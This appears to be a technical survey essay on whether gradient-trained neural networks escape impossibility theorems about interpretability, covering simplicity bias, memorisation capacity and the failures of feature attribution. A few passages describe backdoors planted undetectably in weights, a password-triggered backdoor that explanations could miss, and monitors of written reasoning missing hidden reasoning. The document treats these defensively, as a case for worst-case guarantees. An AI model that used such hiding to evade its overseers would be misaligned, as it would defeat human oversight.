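# Do trained neural networks escape the impossibility results about interpretability?

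## What the impossibility results claim and what could defeat them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the architecture (which components the network has and how they connect) and let a procedure called gradient descent set the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with a body of data and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting program, and in almost all cases nobody knows how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its internal mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

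Researchers have proved, for various meanings of "explain", that no method can explain all neural networks reliably, or quickly, or in only one way. Most of these proofs cover every function in some very broad class. The networks people use are a small and unusual part of any such class because they are trained by gradient descent on real data, and they may have structure that the proofs don't take into account. Whether that structure is enough to restore guarantees is a separate question for each theorem.

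Much interpretability work does without guarantees. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards tools that help with safety work now or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The case for a guarantee is that the behaviours that worry safety researchers most are rare, may appear only in unfamiliar situations, and may leave no trace in what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan,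 Berman and colleagues (2026) want a guarantee that a chosen output will change by no more than a small amount ε, whatever happens in the details that an explanation leaves out. They argue that current tools do not provide one.

### For every method, some network

An impossibility result about interpretability is a theorem that no method of a stated kind can explain every network in a stated class to a stated standard. In other words, for every such method, the class contains a network on which the method fails. That network can differ from method to method, so the theorem does not imply that there is a single network on which every method fails. It also does not imply anything about how often failures occur in practice, because the proof needs only one network per method, and a mathematician can construct that network by hand.

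Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a result of this form about feature visualisation, a technique that searches for the image to which one unit of a network responds most strongly. For any rule that uses such images to predict a unit's responses, and for any unit, there is another unit with the same most and least exciting images, and the same responses to them, on which the rule's largest error is at least half of the unit's output range. Always guessing the midpoint of that range does as well. Such proofs often refer to an adversary who picks the bad network, a word that can mislead. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, call their adversary "shorthand for a universal quantifier", meaning a vivid way to write "for all".

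Machine learning theory has the same gap between theorem and practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers a theorem by Klivans and Sherstov that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every function in a certain class of shallow networks. The class contains the decryption function of a cipher, and an efficient algorithm that learned this function from examples would break the cipher. Practical networks still learn because their data are not ciphertexts. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes the more general point that such classes always contain a target on which gradient descent fails, even if most targets are easy.

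A worst-case theorem leaves open whether interpretability methods work on typical networks, meaning those that training ordinarily produces. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a worst-case result about methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. They then tried two popular methods of this kind on normally trained networks and found both close to random guessing.

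*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a different kind of result, an inequality that holds for every AI system. If the task is complex enough and the system performs well, any completely faithful explanation of the system must be long. Training does not exempt a network from this result, because good performance is one of the conditions that make a long explanation necessary. A network that performs well can have a short explanation only if the task is simpler than it looks or the explanation is not completely faithful.

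### Four kinds of obstacle

Some explanations fail because they are summaries that discard the needed information. A feature attribution gives one score per input, and infinitely many functions share the same scores. Neither more computing power nor a more skilled reader can recover what was discarded. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that any summary will be the same for some different functions, but they prove that those functions can differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test.

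In other cases all the information is available, but the computation takes too long. Anyone with the weights could search for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that reproduces a given behaviour, by trying every subset. But 300 components have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how far cleverer algorithms can improve on this exhaustive search.

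Even with unlimited computing time, researchers could not decide between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It may compute "at least one is on, and not both", or it may compute "the left without the right, or the right without the left". Both accounts give the same output for all four inputs. Researchers call an explanation identifiable when the evidence rules out the alternatives, and here evidence about behaviour alone cannot rule out either account.

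The last obstacle is deliberate cryptographic hiding. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a network that appears only on inputs meeting a hidden condition, the trigger. In a 2022 result that Christiano and colleagues summarise, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor so that no feasible computation can tell the altered network from a clean one, even given all the weights. The barrier is again running time, but here someone creates it deliberately, so the network's origin matters a great deal.

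*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) groups theorems about AI by five mechanisms: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Lossy summaries and rival explanations would both count as indistinguishability, and slow searches and cryptographic hiding as intractability. The induction group includes the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when every possible problem is equally likely. Some algorithms do outperform others when the problems have structure, and structure can likewise keep an impossibility result about interpretability from applying.

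### What knowledge of the class is worth

Suppose a sealed box takes 20 yes/no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and returns a number. An investigator can choose the inputs and read the result. If the box could compute any function, the investigator has to try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs to know which function it is, because the first 1,048,575 results don't constrain the last one.

Now suppose the investigator knows that the box computes a constant plus a weighted sum:

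f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Setting every input to 0 gives c. Switching on one input at a time gives c + w₁, then c + w₂, and so on. After 21 queries the investigator can predict all 1,048,576 outputs without error. If the formula may also contain a term for each of the 190 pairs of inputs, the investigator needs 211 queries.

The box could be physically the same in both cases. An investigator who does not know that the function is a weighted sum gets the same 21 answers but can conclude nothing from them about the other inputs, because that inference depends on knowing the function's class.

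Such knowledge has to suit the method, though. Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualisation stays unreliable for several classes of function, including weighted sums of two or more inputs. The highest and lowest points of a weighted sum reveal the sign of each weight and the total of their sizes, but not how that total divides among the inputs. Querying one input at a time succeeds on these same functions.

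An investigator studying a real network isn't given the formula and has to test a proposed one, say on 1,000 random inputs. If the weighted sum is wrong on 1% of inputs, the test will miss this about once in 23,000 tries. If it is wrong on a single input, the test will miss it 99.9% of the time. "Worst case" can therefore mean either the worst network in a class or the worst input to one network. Evidence that trained networks behave well on ordinary inputs addresses the first meaning but may not address the second, which is the one that matters for a backdoor.

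### Four properties

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to favour functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data. The description length K(f) is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times, which is long to write out but can be produced by one line of code. In an idealised model of the bias, the probability that training finds a particular function f, among those that fit the data, is proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so ten extra bits make a function about a thousand times less likely. No program can compute K in general, so experiments have to use proxies for it.

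Smoothness means that small changes of input cause only small changes of output. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for all pairs of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2, so each known value pins down a whole neighbourhood.

Effective dimension is the number of directions, in inputs, activations or weights, that matter to the function. A function of d inputs has effective dimension k if f(x) ≈ g(Ux), where U reduces the d inputs to k combinations. Sampling a smooth function of 20 inputs between 0 and 1 on a grid with ten steps per input requires 10²⁰ cells. If only three known inputs matter, a thousand cells are enough. For activations, one common count is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. This count is exactly 10 when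 ten directions have equal variance and a thousand others have none. Greenspan and colleagues cite low-variance directions in activations as a sign that many directions are irrelevant noise to the network. Low variance on typical inputs does not prove that a direction is harmless on all inputs, and they want a bound on how much the neglected directions can affect the output.

Modularity is the division of a network into parts that interact strongly inside and weakly with each other. A standard score for it is

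Q = (share of connection strength that lies inside modules) − (share expected by chance)

A search through all subsets of 100 components must check about 10³⁰ cases. If the components fall into ten groups of ten that work independently, the search can take one group at a time and check only 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 cases.

### What "trained" has to mean

A network does not have any of these properties merely because it fits its data. Geirhos and colleagues included in their theorem the class of networks trained by empirical risk minimisation, which means making the average error on the training data as small as possible, and the impossibility result still held. Many networks fit the same data, and which one training produces depends on the combination of architecture, starting weights, data and optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights at each step). An argument that trained networks are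 special therefore has to draw on all four.

Training does not produce every possible network. Parity functions, for example, indicate whether an odd number of certain chosen inputs are on. A modest network can compute any of them, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves that gradient descent on the full training set cannot learn all of them in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. This limit on learning helps interpretability because it shrinks the set of networks that anyone will have to explain. It no longer helps if somebody edits the weights after training, or chooses the data or the starting weights with a secret purpose.

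Whether an impossibility theorem applies to a particular trained network depends on three questions. Does the proof's counterexample still hold when only trained networks are considered? Is there a positive theorem, proving that some method works for the narrower class? Has anyone measured the required property in large models? A guarantee is restored when there is a positive theorem and evidence that the network belongs to the class it covers.

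Showing that training would not produce an impossibility result's counterexample is not enough by itself to defeat the result. Geirhos and colleagues wired a six-unit circuit into an image classifier so that a unit that responds to photographs of feathers produces a visualisation of a donut. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but they found a similar failure in the unaltered classifier. In the first two thirds of its layers, the visualisation for a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as it resembled photographs of other classes.

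A positive theorem usually depends on a quantitative condition. In the same work, knowing the Lipschitz constant helps a user tell whether a unit's response is nearer its maximum or its minimum only when the constant is small. A measured value below the threshold would satisfy that condition, but a general claim that networks are fairly smooth would not.

Researchers are starting to measure large models, but often not the quantities a theorem needs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret networks neuron by neuron, but it is neither a Lipschitz constant nor a modularity score. In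 a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the result is based on and proposes repeating the work on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has never encountered, where a guarantee would be most useful.

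## Explanations shorter than the network: simplicity bias

An explanation is most useful when it is much shorter than the thing it explains. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves several theorems about how short an explanation of an AI system can be. Rao treats the system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and has description length K(g). If a reader can cope with at most k bits, the explanation must satisfy K(g) ≤ k, and the theorems concern the smallest error such an explanation can have.

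### A shorter explanation must err somewhere

Rao's central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f give different outputs on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). An explanation with no errors therefore needs K(f) bits.

This theorem holds for every function, so training can only affect how large K(f) is, and K(f) may be far smaller than the file of weights. For example, a network with a billion weights might only compute whether its input contains an even number of ones, and one line of code would be an exact explanation of that network.

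The theorem guarantees only one error. For a yes/no network, that is enough to put the worst-case error at its maximum, but the average error could still be tiny. To describe how error falls as explanations get longer, Rao calls a function α-compressible if, for every error level δ, some explanation of at most c · δ^(−α) bits reaches it, where c is a constant. If α is 1 and the formula gives a limit of one megabyte for an error of 10%, the limit is ten megabytes for 1% and a hundred for 0.1%. With a measured α for a large network, a user could work out how much accuracy each extra page of explanation adds, but the experiments on simplicity bias don't measure α.

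For a smooth function of d inputs with Lipschitz constant L, Rao's upper bound on the explanation's length is proportional to (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ), the number of bits needed to store one value for every cell of a fine grid. Halving the permitted error δ multiplies the length by roughly 2^d. Rao also argues that an explanation confined to a ball of radius r around one input needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The proof works if the ball is so small that a single value is accurate enough everywhere in it. In a larger ball, the function can take a different value in each cell, and the proof leaves out the bits needed to store those values.

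### Most functions have no short explanation

K(f) is large for a typical function. For example, almost every function that turns seven bits into one has a K(f) of more than 100 bits. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. There is one program of length zero, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of up to 100 bits. Even if each program computed a different function, they would cover less than 2¹⁰¹ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻²⁷ of the functions, or about 7 in a billion. This holds in any programming language, as long as the same language is used for all the functions.

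Rao extends the counting argument to explanations that are only approximately right. Any fixed g agrees with a randomly chosen f on about half the inputs. The chance that it does noticeably better shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs, and there are too few short g's for any of them to be likely to do so. With 20-bit inputs, for example, for all but a negligible share of functions, no program of up to 1,000 bits gets more than 52% of the answers right, compared with 50% for guessing.

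Rao makes a stronger claim, that the error is at least 1/4 even for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers. This is too strong, because a program that stores three quarters of the table and guesses the rest will err on only about 1/8 of the inputs. The proof does support an error of at least 1/4 for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is enough to show that a random function has no useful short explanation.

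### Random weights rarely give random functions

A developer starts with random weights, which is not the same as starting with a random function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis investigated which functions random weights produce. They used the same seven-bit functions and a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which could compute almost all of them. They sampled the weights up to 10¹⁰ times, without any training, and counted how often each function came up.

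They used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the idea behind zip files, as a proxy for K. The 128 answers, in a fixed order, form a string, and the measure is low when the string keeps repeating earlier patterns.

The functions' frequencies in the sample closely followed the formula 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸), where r is the function's rank from most to least common. This formula has no adjustable parameters and gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and almost certainly none would appear twice in the sample. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but they get this figure by extending the formula far beyond the data, since ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities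 much below one in ten billion.

Other measures of complexity gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input. The researchers also recorded how a larger network, a four-layer convolutional one, labelled 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection under random weights. They measured the complexity of these labellings by the critical sample ratio, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between the network's answers lie around the images. Simple labellings were again much more likely.

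None of these networks had been trained. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether the bias survives training. In each experiment they trained between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks from fresh random weights, usually stopping as soon as a network classified all its training examples correctly, and counted how often training reached each function. They compared this with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they estimated the probability with Gaussian processes, which model infinitely wide networks exactly.

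The two probabilities agreed closely for three types of network, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The choice of optimiser and the batch size made smaller differences. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the way weights map to functions, and only secondarily from gradient descent. Their definition of a function is the weak point for interpretability. They count two networks as computing the same function if both give the same labels on the test examples, even if the networks differ on some strange input outside the test set.

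In these experiments nobody could vary the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using networks with a particular activation function (tanh), in which the bias weakens as the spread of the random starting weights increases. They trained ten-layer networks of this kind on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a strong bias made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with a weak bias, but both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. In larger experiments with digits and photographs, a wider spread of starting weights also went with more complex functions and more errors.

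Even in the networks with the weak bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because there are so many more complex functions.

### Simple compared with what?

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks with the strong bias, the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, and Mingard and colleagues found experimentally in 2025 that an untrained network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If complexity were spread evenly from 0 to 128 bits, which is an idealisation, about 78% of these networks would have a program of 100 bits or fewer, compared with 7 in a billion of all functions.

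That is a huge change, and it means the typical function is no longer random, but an even spread still isn't concentrated on short functions. Where a trained network falls in the range depends on the data. As the training set grew, the functions that training found clustered more closely around the complexity of the target. So a trained network is roughly as complex as what it has learned, which agrees with Suzuki and Wang's result that good performance on a complex task requires a long explanation.

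Training can even produce a function with no short description, if the data have none. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones. Popular networks still learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. A long list of random labels cannot be compressed, so a network that reproduces it has no short description either.

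Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, also dispute the usual account of why simplicity matters. Theorems in classical learning theory show that if a class of models is too limited to fit arbitrary data, a model from it that does well in training will probably do about as well on new data. More recently, Mingard and co-authors, among others, have credited success to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. The philosophers know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. Proofs that compressible networks generalise well give strong results only when the models that fit the data are compressible under a code chosen in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. The assumption might be true because the world is simple, or because people collect and sort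 data in ways that leave simple patterns in it.

The argument about explanation length does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only that training finds functions with short descriptions, whether or not such functions generalise. The same paper makes a second point that does apply here. Description length depends on the language used, and a language that gives one function a short description can give another a long one. Rao relies on a theorem that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. For a function of 128 bits, that program may be longer than any description length the experiment measured. For a network with gigabytes of content, its length hardly matters. However, even a short description of the network, written as a program, can be very hard for a person to follow.

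It is also unclear how far the measured bias extends. The exact results concern special cases. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent provably finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list other settings where mathematics describes learning completely, such as networks without non-linear steps. They are optimistic about extending such theory to realistic networks, but they expect it to emphasise accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. A prediction about the average network would not by itself guarantee anything about a particular one. Mingard and colleagues (2025) also suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the one already present in random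 weights.

### More data buys more complexity

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of how the bias changes with the amount of data. They model a learner as someone trying to send the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model p, and then spends extra bits wherever the model predicts badly. For N examples, the part of the total that depends on the choice of model is

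L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that its imperfect predictions waste.

Suppose a crude model takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better one takes 11,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The better model takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so its savings make up for the longer description after 25,000 examples. The ideal learner picks the crude model when it has less data than that and the better one when it has more.

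Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digits' colours partly predicted the answer. Small watermarks on the images predicted it better, but using them required the network to memorise many patterns. According to the theory, a network should rely on colour when data are scarce, on shape when there are more data, and on watermarks only when there are enough examples to justify memorising them. They report that trained networks went through the same sequence of solutions as the ideal compressor. They did not test language models.

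The colour stage is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts well in the training data and fails elsewhere. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues against trusting simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve vision, so a trivial method that seems to succeed at it is probably exploiting something superficial. This is an objection to relying on simplicity bias to make networks reliable, but it is less of a problem for explanation, because a network that only looks at colour has a short and accurate explanation. However, the user may never consider that explanation. "Recognises small digits" and "recognises the colour that small digits usually have" are both short, and they agree on most of the training data.

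If the same formula applies to large language models, a fact that takes 50 bits to store is worth storing if it saves more than 50 bits in predicting the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With that much text, even fairly obscure facts can save more bits than they take to store.

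### Two gigabytes of facts

Compressing a network gives only an upper bound on K(f), because a better compressor might exist. Researchers can show that K(f) is large by training a network on randomly generated facts. By the counting argument, almost every such collection of facts has no short description, so a network that reproduces the collection has none either.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the employer determined the city where they worked. There were 300 universities, for instance, so naming one takes about 8 bits. These details and a random pronoun come to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers used the accuracy of a trained model's answers to calculate the least information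 the model must contain.

The measured capacity was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

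Morris and colleagues used random strings instead of biographies and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight file don't hold retrievable information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (2026)* combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites Lu and colleagues' estimate that a model trained with 100 passes through the public database Wikidata would need about one trillion parameters to memorise all its facts.

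A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues put the weight file for a model of this size at about 32 gigabytes, so at 2 bits per parameter an exact explanation might be a sixteenth as long as the network. It would still fill 2,000 books of a million characters each. If the model's capacity is full of facts that do not follow from one another, no shorter explanation can reproduce all its answers.

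These figures are capacities, not measurements of a deployed model. The capacity table of Morris and colleagues stops at 6.9 million parameters, less than a thousandth of 8 billion. Real facts, unlike random ones, are partly predictable from each other, and real training text contains plenty of junk. A particular model's true content could be well below 2 gigabytes. But it would have to be at least a thousand times smaller than 2 gigabytes before a person could read the explanation, and simplicity bias gives no reason to expect that.

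### Leaving the facts out

Most researchers want to know how a model looks up a birthday and reasons with the result, rather than to have a list of every birthday it has stored. Suppose the network's function has the form f(x) = m(x, T), where T is a table of facts and m is the general mechanism that uses it. An account of m alone could be short, since K(m) may be much smaller than K(f), though the storage experiments do not determine how large K(m) is. Such an account would not contradict Rao's theorem. It explains m exactly, but m is a different function that takes the facts as a second input. It is not an explanation of f in Rao's sense, because it cannot predict the answer to any question that depends on a stored fact.

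An explanation could also recover some of the facts by referring to a public record. It would then need only one bit per person, instead of 8, to mark whether the network has stored the correct university. Suppose the network has stored 2 billion facts, a random half of the 4 billion in the record. The marks then take 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. A rule could replace many of these marks, for example that the network has stored the facts that appear often in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on repeated exposure suggest that such a rule would be partly right. Where the network gives a wrong answer, the explanation must include that answer too.

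All this assumes that a network's mechanism can be separated from the facts it stores. Morris and colleagues divide what a model stores differently. They count information as memorised if it concerns the particular training set, and as generalisation if it concerns the process that produced the data. They estimate the split by comparing the model with a larger one trained on more text. The capital of France would mostly count as generalisation, since the larger model has it too. Their method also measures only amounts of information and does not identify any part of the network that holds the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store nearly the same 2 bits per parameter even without one of the two main kinds of layer, and they infer that knowledge is packed compactly across all the layers. An investigator therefore cannot count on finding a separate store of facts to set aside.

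The omission is also a safety risk. A backdoor triggered by a 128-bit password needs little more than 128 bits of storage, about one part in 125 million of 2 gigabytes. An explanation that leaves out the stored details could also leave out the backdoor, without any change in its average error on ordinary inputs.

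## Feature attributions no better than guessing: local smoothness

People often want to know much less about a network than its whole function. If a bank's network rejects a loan application, the applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would have helped. Many developers answer such questions with feature attributions, which give each input feature a score. The worst-case theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a user who relies on scores from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, may do no better than guessing. The proof uses functions that change direction at some distance from the input being explained. A smooth function cannot change quickly, so assuming smoothness looks like a way to avoid the result.

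### Two rules for the scores

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare the example x with a baseline, which can be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a whole collection, such as the training data. A feature's SHAP score is the average change in the output when that feature's value is switched from the baseline's to x's. The average covers every choice of which other features have already been switched. Integrated Gradients averages the output's slope with respect to the feature along the straight line from the baseline to x, then multiplies that average by the feature's value in x minus its value in the baseline.

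Both methods are complete and linear, and the theorem covers every method with these two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E f(X)

where φⱼ is the score of feature j and X is a random input from the baseline. Linearity means that if f is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one its own function would get alone.

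If f is a weighted sum, these rules work well. The score of feature j is its weight wⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its baseline average. A user who knows that f is a weighted sum can recover the weight exactly by dividing the score by that difference, provided the difference is not zero.

### A test that uses only the scores

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues let the user apply any rule, even a partly random one, that turns the scores into an answer. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of the answer "rises" among all functions in the class that rise in a given way near x. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of the answer "falls" among those that fall in a given way. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. They proved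 that every rule satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule has a better guarantee than one that ignores the scores.

The same inequality holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "flat" and "rising". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted near-zero Shapley values (the scores that SHAP computes) to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow from the scores.

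The proof needs two conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of x, which is nearly always true. The class must also contain every function that follows the chosen behaviour near x and continues in straight lines elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, compute exactly the functions made of flat pieces joined together, so large enough ones meet this second condition.

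### One score for a rise and a fall

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single feature. The example is x = 0.1, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and δ is 0.2, so the neighbourhood runs from −0.1 to 0.3. With one feature, completeness alone determines the score:

score = f(0.1) − (average of f between −1 and 1)

A function can equal 0 at x and rise with slope 1 throughout the neighbourhood, then stay level to the right of the neighbourhood and follow a line of slope β to the left. Its score is 0.02 + 0.2025β, which is about 1 if β is about 5 and about −1 if β is about −5. Changing β can produce any other score without changing the function near x.

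A β of about −0.1 gives this rising function a score of 0. Turning the function upside down gives a falling function that also scores 0. A rule that uses only scores cannot distinguish the two. If it outputs "falls" with probability h when the score is 0, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h, so their sum is at most 1. The proof for many features uses functions that depend only on feature j, so by linearity every other feature scores 0.

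The counterexample is not a wild function. It has three straight pieces, and away from x it is flatter than it is near x.

### A limit on the slope

The calculation below, which is not from the paper, illustrates whether smoothness helps in the same one-dimensional setting. Suppose the user knows that the slope of f is always between −L and L. Adding a constant to f does not change the score, so let f(0.1) = 0.

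The steepest possible rise near x is f(t) = L(t − 0.1). It equals −0.2L at the left edge of the neighbourhood and 0.2L at the right edge, and its average inside is zero. For the lowest score, the rest of the function must be as high as possible, so it climbs with slope L on both sides as it moves away from x. The areas under it are

- left: 0.9 × (−0.2L) + L × 0.9²/2 = 0.225L
- right: 0.7 × 0.2L + L × 0.7²/2 = 0.385L

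The total is 0.61L over the interval from −1 to 1, which has length 2, so the average is 0.305L and the score is −0.305L. The score is highest when the function descends on both sides instead. The areas are then −0.585L and −0.105L, the average is −0.345L, and the score is 0.345L. The ranges for the steepest fall are the mirror image.

| Behaviour near x | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
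| Steepest rise | −0.305L | 0.345L |
| Steepest fall | −0.345L | 0.305L |

Any score between −0.305L and 0.305L is consistent with both the steepest rise and the steepest fall, whose scores together span −0.345L to 0.345L. Functions that change direction inside the neighbourhood can score up to ±0.505L. Every number in the table is a multiple of L, so making the network smoother shrinks the scores and the ambiguous range by the same factor, which doesn't help the user.

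If x were 0 instead of 0.1, the two ranges would be identical and the score would carry no information about the direction. The score would be more informative if the function stayed straight for longer. The ranges for the steepest rise and the steepest fall stop overlapping once the radius of the straight part exceeds about 0.65, when the straight part covers roughly two thirds of the baseline.

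Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the general theorem. They note that their proof needs only piecewise linear functions with a limited slope, so bounding the Lipschitz constant isn't enough to escape the theorem. Having few linear pieces isn't enough either, since the counterexample can be built with three.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, attack SHAP with small explicit functions. One of them has two yes/no features and these outputs:

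| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25, even though feature 2 cannot change the output as long as feature 1 equals 1. Létoffé and colleagues build functions of continuous inputs with the same defect, some with a limited slope and some that are differentiable as many times as one likes. SHAP deliberately averages over cases where feature 1 is 0, in which feature 2 does matter, so the score can mislead someone who wants to know what happens near (1, 1).

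Attributions can also fail on functions that are very simple in other ways. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for methods that score whole groups.

Smoothness does help a user who can query the network directly. If the output changes by ε somewhere in the neighbourhood and the slope is at most L, the output must also change noticeably at nearby inputs, so enough random queries will find the change. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that hold a watermark, in a model with a Lipschitz constant of 1. About 20,000 queries are enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this would not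 work for a whole photograph.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often the scores from five methods mislead in practice. They trained ten networks from different random starts on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of data at each step. The classifiers reached average test accuracies between 80% and 100%.

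They then took 20 test examples per dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. In the recourse task, the user has to tell whether raising or lowering the feature leads to a higher output on average. In the spurious-feature task, the user has to tell whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers computed the network's outputs for the altered examples, so they knew the right answers.

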